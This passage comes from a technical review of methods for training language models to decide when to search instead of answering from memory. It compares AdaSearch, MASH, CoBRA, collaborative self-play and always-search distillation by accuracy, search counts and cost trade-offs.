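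AdaSearch made about a third fewer searches than Search-R1 on Qwen, and its accuracy was about two points lower on each model. The bonus in the fourth row uses similar labels but adds them to the reward for answering. Lin and colleagues suspect that the bonus did worse because its labels came from the model before training, and what the model can answer changes as it trains.

The written judgment lets people see how the model decided whether to search, which Lin and colleagues consider essential in areas such as medicine and finance. The decision can still be wrong. When asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, a novel by Mary Elizabeth Braddon, the model wrote that it remembered the author as "Mrs. Wilkie Collins", decided that it knew enough and gave that answer.

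### Three other training signals

In the earlier *SMART* paper, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o break questions into steps, mark whether each step needed a tool, and give a reason for each choice. They then trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to imitate these examples. Tool use fell by 24% on average and performance rose by 37% in relative terms. On questions about changing facts, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 67% with half as many tool calls. But every model was trained on the same labels, so the 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer from memory on the same steps as the 70-billion-parameter one. This method can teach a model which kinds of steps usually need a tool, but not what that particular model knows.

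*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) trains models with a search penalty that depends on their other attempts at the same question. If one attempt was right without searching, a right answer that used one search might get half the reward, and one that used two searches a quarter. In the strictest version, both get nothing. The advantage is that a search isn't penalized when the model never succeeds without one. But a lucky guess can make a search look unnecessary. For example, a model with a 10% chance of being right from memory will be right at least once in eight such attempts 57% of the time.

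Gul and colleagues found that training often produced a model that always searched or never searched, so they first showed the model 1,000 examples with a randomly chosen number of searches. The strict version then answered 56.4% of Natural Questions correctly with an average of 0.64 searches per question, while Search-R1 answered 57.3% correctly with one search per question. Across all three datasets, the strict version made about half as many searches as Search-R1 and was one point less accurate.

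They also removed the search tool from the trained model and counted any attempt to search as "I don't know". This worked about as well as the best method that trains abstention directly, but it should fail on facts that are hard to find. For the obscure fact in the earlier example, k is 0.05 and s is 0.08. If a search halves the reward, the expected reward is 0.04 for searching and 0.05 for guessing, so the best policy is to guess.

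CoBRA comes closest to training on the search gain itself. Zou and colleagues made two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that never searches and one that always does, and ran both on every training question. Where one version had clearly higher utility, they trained the model to copy it. On the remaining questions they used reinforcement learning, forcing the model to search in some attempts and forbidding it to in others. Every attempt in the group with the higher average got a bonus that grew with the difference between the two groups' averages.

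The final model got 57.3% of questions right with 1.24 searches each. Before reinforcement learning it had got 48.2% right with 0.89, and the version that always searched got 49.0% right with 1.53. To see where the gain came from, Zou and colleagues sorted held-out questions by which version had done better:

| Questions | Never search: right | Always search: right | CoBRA: right | CoBRA's searching |
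|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory did better | 76.0% | 55.7% | 58.2% | Searched on 16.4% |
| Search did better | 15.4% | 89.4% | 90.3% | Searched on 98.8% |
| Both did well | 89.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 1.02 searches each |

CoBRA separated the first two groups very well, but it then answered many questions in the first group wrongly from memory. In all three groups, it was about as accurate as the version that always searches. Most of its eight-point lead over that version therefore probably comes from questions that both versions had got wrong. This suggests that the lead reflects better searching more than better decisions about whether to search. In the last group, CoBRA searched too much by its own standard. With the researchers' penalty of 0.10 per search, its utility was 0.86, compared with 0.90 for never searching.

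### Learning by having to inform others

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) trains three copies of Gemma 2 9B to answer questions together. One copy has no tools and asks the other two for help. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search PubMed, a database of medical research. A helper can search, answer confidently, or give an answer marked as a guess. The asker then chooses a final answer, and all three receive the same reward, which is the quality of that answer minus a small penalty for each search.

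Nobody tells the helpers when to search or hedge, but the game gives them a reason to do both well. Suppose the first helper is right 80% of the time if it searches and the second, with the wrong database, 30%. Either is right 30% of the time if it guesses, and a search costs 0.05. The asker prefers a confident answer to a guess and otherwise picks at random. Each cell shows the average reward of the first helper, then the second:

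| | Second helper searches | Second helper guesses |
|---|---|---|
| First helper searches | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| First helper guesses | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 |

The first helper does better by searching, no matter what the second one does. The second then does better by guessing and marking its answer as a guess, because a confident answer from the wrong database would compete with the right answer. Eisenstein and colleagues prove that this is the only stable outcome in such a game when the better search clearly beats guessing and the other search either isn't worth doing or is much worse.

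They then tested the trained model alone. With Wikipedia, it searched on 48% of PopQA questions instead of almost all of them, and its score for word overlap with the right answer fell only from 33.8 to 32.1. With PubMed, which is of little use for these questions, searching less raised the score from 11.2 to 23.5.

A variation in the training supports their explanation. When the asker could see which helper was speaking, it could learn which one to trust on each subject without relying on the helpers' expressed confidence. The helpers' hedging then became a much worse guide to whether they were right.

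### The case for always searching

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, argue that small models shouldn't decide for themselves whether to search. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-1.7B searched 1.7 times per question and Qwen3-32B searched 3.0 times, although the small model knows far less. Training the small model to imitate the large one's successful searches raised its score only from 42.3 to 47.9, partly because the large model sometimes relied on facts that the small one hadn't learned.

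The researchers therefore kept only the examples in which the large model looked everything up. After training on these, the small model searched 2.5 times per question and scored 57.6, close to the large model's 60.3, in about a third of the time. (Both used the 32-billion-parameter model to summarize their search results, so the small agent wasn't entirely small.)

They also checked whether the small model could safely skip some searches. A probe picked out the queries that each model was most likely to answer correctly from memory, and the model had to answer those without searching. Skipping 10% of searches lowered the large model's score by 0.6 points and the small model's by 15.0.

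The small model may still be able to tell what it knows despite this result, because the test always skipped a fixed share of searches, however low the probe's confidence was. If the model knows almost none of the answers, even the 10% with the highest confidence will be mostly wrong. Skipping a search only when confidence passed a high threshold would have done less harm, but it would also have saved very few searches.

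The instructions for always searching also tell the model to trust the results, which looks risky on the open web. In a test with misleading summaries, however, the trained model lost 4.8 points, compared with 15.3 for the untrained model.

### When each policy is worth it

Dividing the searches a policy saves by the right answers it loses puts these results on a common scale. If a right answer is worth more than that many searches, always searching is better. The comparisons are rough because the studies score answers differently.

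| Policy compared with always searching | Points lost | Searches saved per question | Always search if a right answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, skipping 5% of searches | 4.8 | 0.12 | 3 searches |
| Collaborative self-play on EntityQuestions | 8.7 | 0.63 | 7 searches |
| Cost per search, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.9 | 0.87 | 18 searches |
| AdaSearch, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.1 | 0.56 | 27 searches |
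| MASH on Natural Questions | 0.9 | 0.36 | 38 searches |
| Qwen3-32B, skipping 10% of searches | 0.6 | 0.30 | 50 searches |

At the earlier prices, a right answer is worth 20 searches, so only the last three policies are worth using. If a wrong answer also does 80 cents of harm, getting it right is worth 100 searches, and always searching is the better choice in every row.

A search can also carry risks that matter much more than its fee. Lin and colleagues point out that a query may leak private information and that the results may be malicious. If a query would have to include a patient's details, even a small model might do better to answer from memory or ask the user.

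### Do the gains carry over?

Decisions about when to search don't transfer well from one model to another, as the failed attempt to copy Qwen3-32B shows. The training methods transfer better. AdaSearch worked on two model families, and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it scored 2.1 points higher in accuracy and 4.2 points higher in F1 than training that penalizes each search. But none of these studies trained a leading commercial model, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

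Lin and colleagues repeated the training and testing with a weaker keyword search. Accuracy fell, but the F1 score stayed about the same. They count this as robustness, but it could equally be a weakness, because AdaSearch's labels depend only on k and so don't teach the model to search less when searching becomes less useful. *KbSD* (2026) tries to fix this by considering both how reliable the model's memory is and how good the retrieved evidence is.

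Results on new questions are mixed. After collaborative self-play, the model with Wikipedia lost only 0.3 points on Natural Questions while searching on a fifth of the questions. On EntityQuestions, which asks about more obscure subjects, it searched too little and lost 8.7 points. Liu, Sun and colleagues' model, trained only on HotpotQA, beat ordinary imitation by 8.5 points on Frames, a set of complex research questions. It did no better than imitation on the harder BrowseComp-Plus, scoring 10.0 against 10.1, but the search engine and document collection were also new to it.

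CoBRA was also used to train a model for a music recommendation service. During training, searches fell from 39% to 25% of requests while recommendations improved. Because the model was trained on music requests, this shows that the method works on a new subject, but not that a trained model can handle subjects it wasn't trained on.

### Better self-knowledge or just fewer searches?

The number of searches alone can't show whether a model has learned what it knows, so its choices should again be compared with random ones, as described earlier. On Natural Questions, MASH does better than random choice. It skipped 36% of its searches and got 56% of the questions right. Skipping the same share at random would have got about 46% right, given that a similar model trained without search got 26% right from memory.

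AdaSearch's decisions are also clearly better than chance. On Qwen2.5-3B, 45% of the answers it gave without searching were right, compared with the roughly 23% that a random choice of when to search would give. Training with a penalty for each search reached 36%, so even this crude method taught the model something about its memory. Making the penalty five times as large led the model to skip more searches, but the figure stayed at 36%, so the model was no better at choosing which ones to skip.

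Eisenstein and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They fixed the number of searches, let each model choose which questions to use them on, and had the untrained model write all the answers, so results could differ only because of those choices. The untrained model chose barely better than random, and all the trained models chose better than it did.

SMART sometimes changed only the number of tool calls. On its harder mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 1.9 calls per problem to 0.9, but the share of problems on which it used a tool without needing one barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%.

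Even the good results could come from learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this by comparing two models trained on different text, but none of these studies repeated that check.
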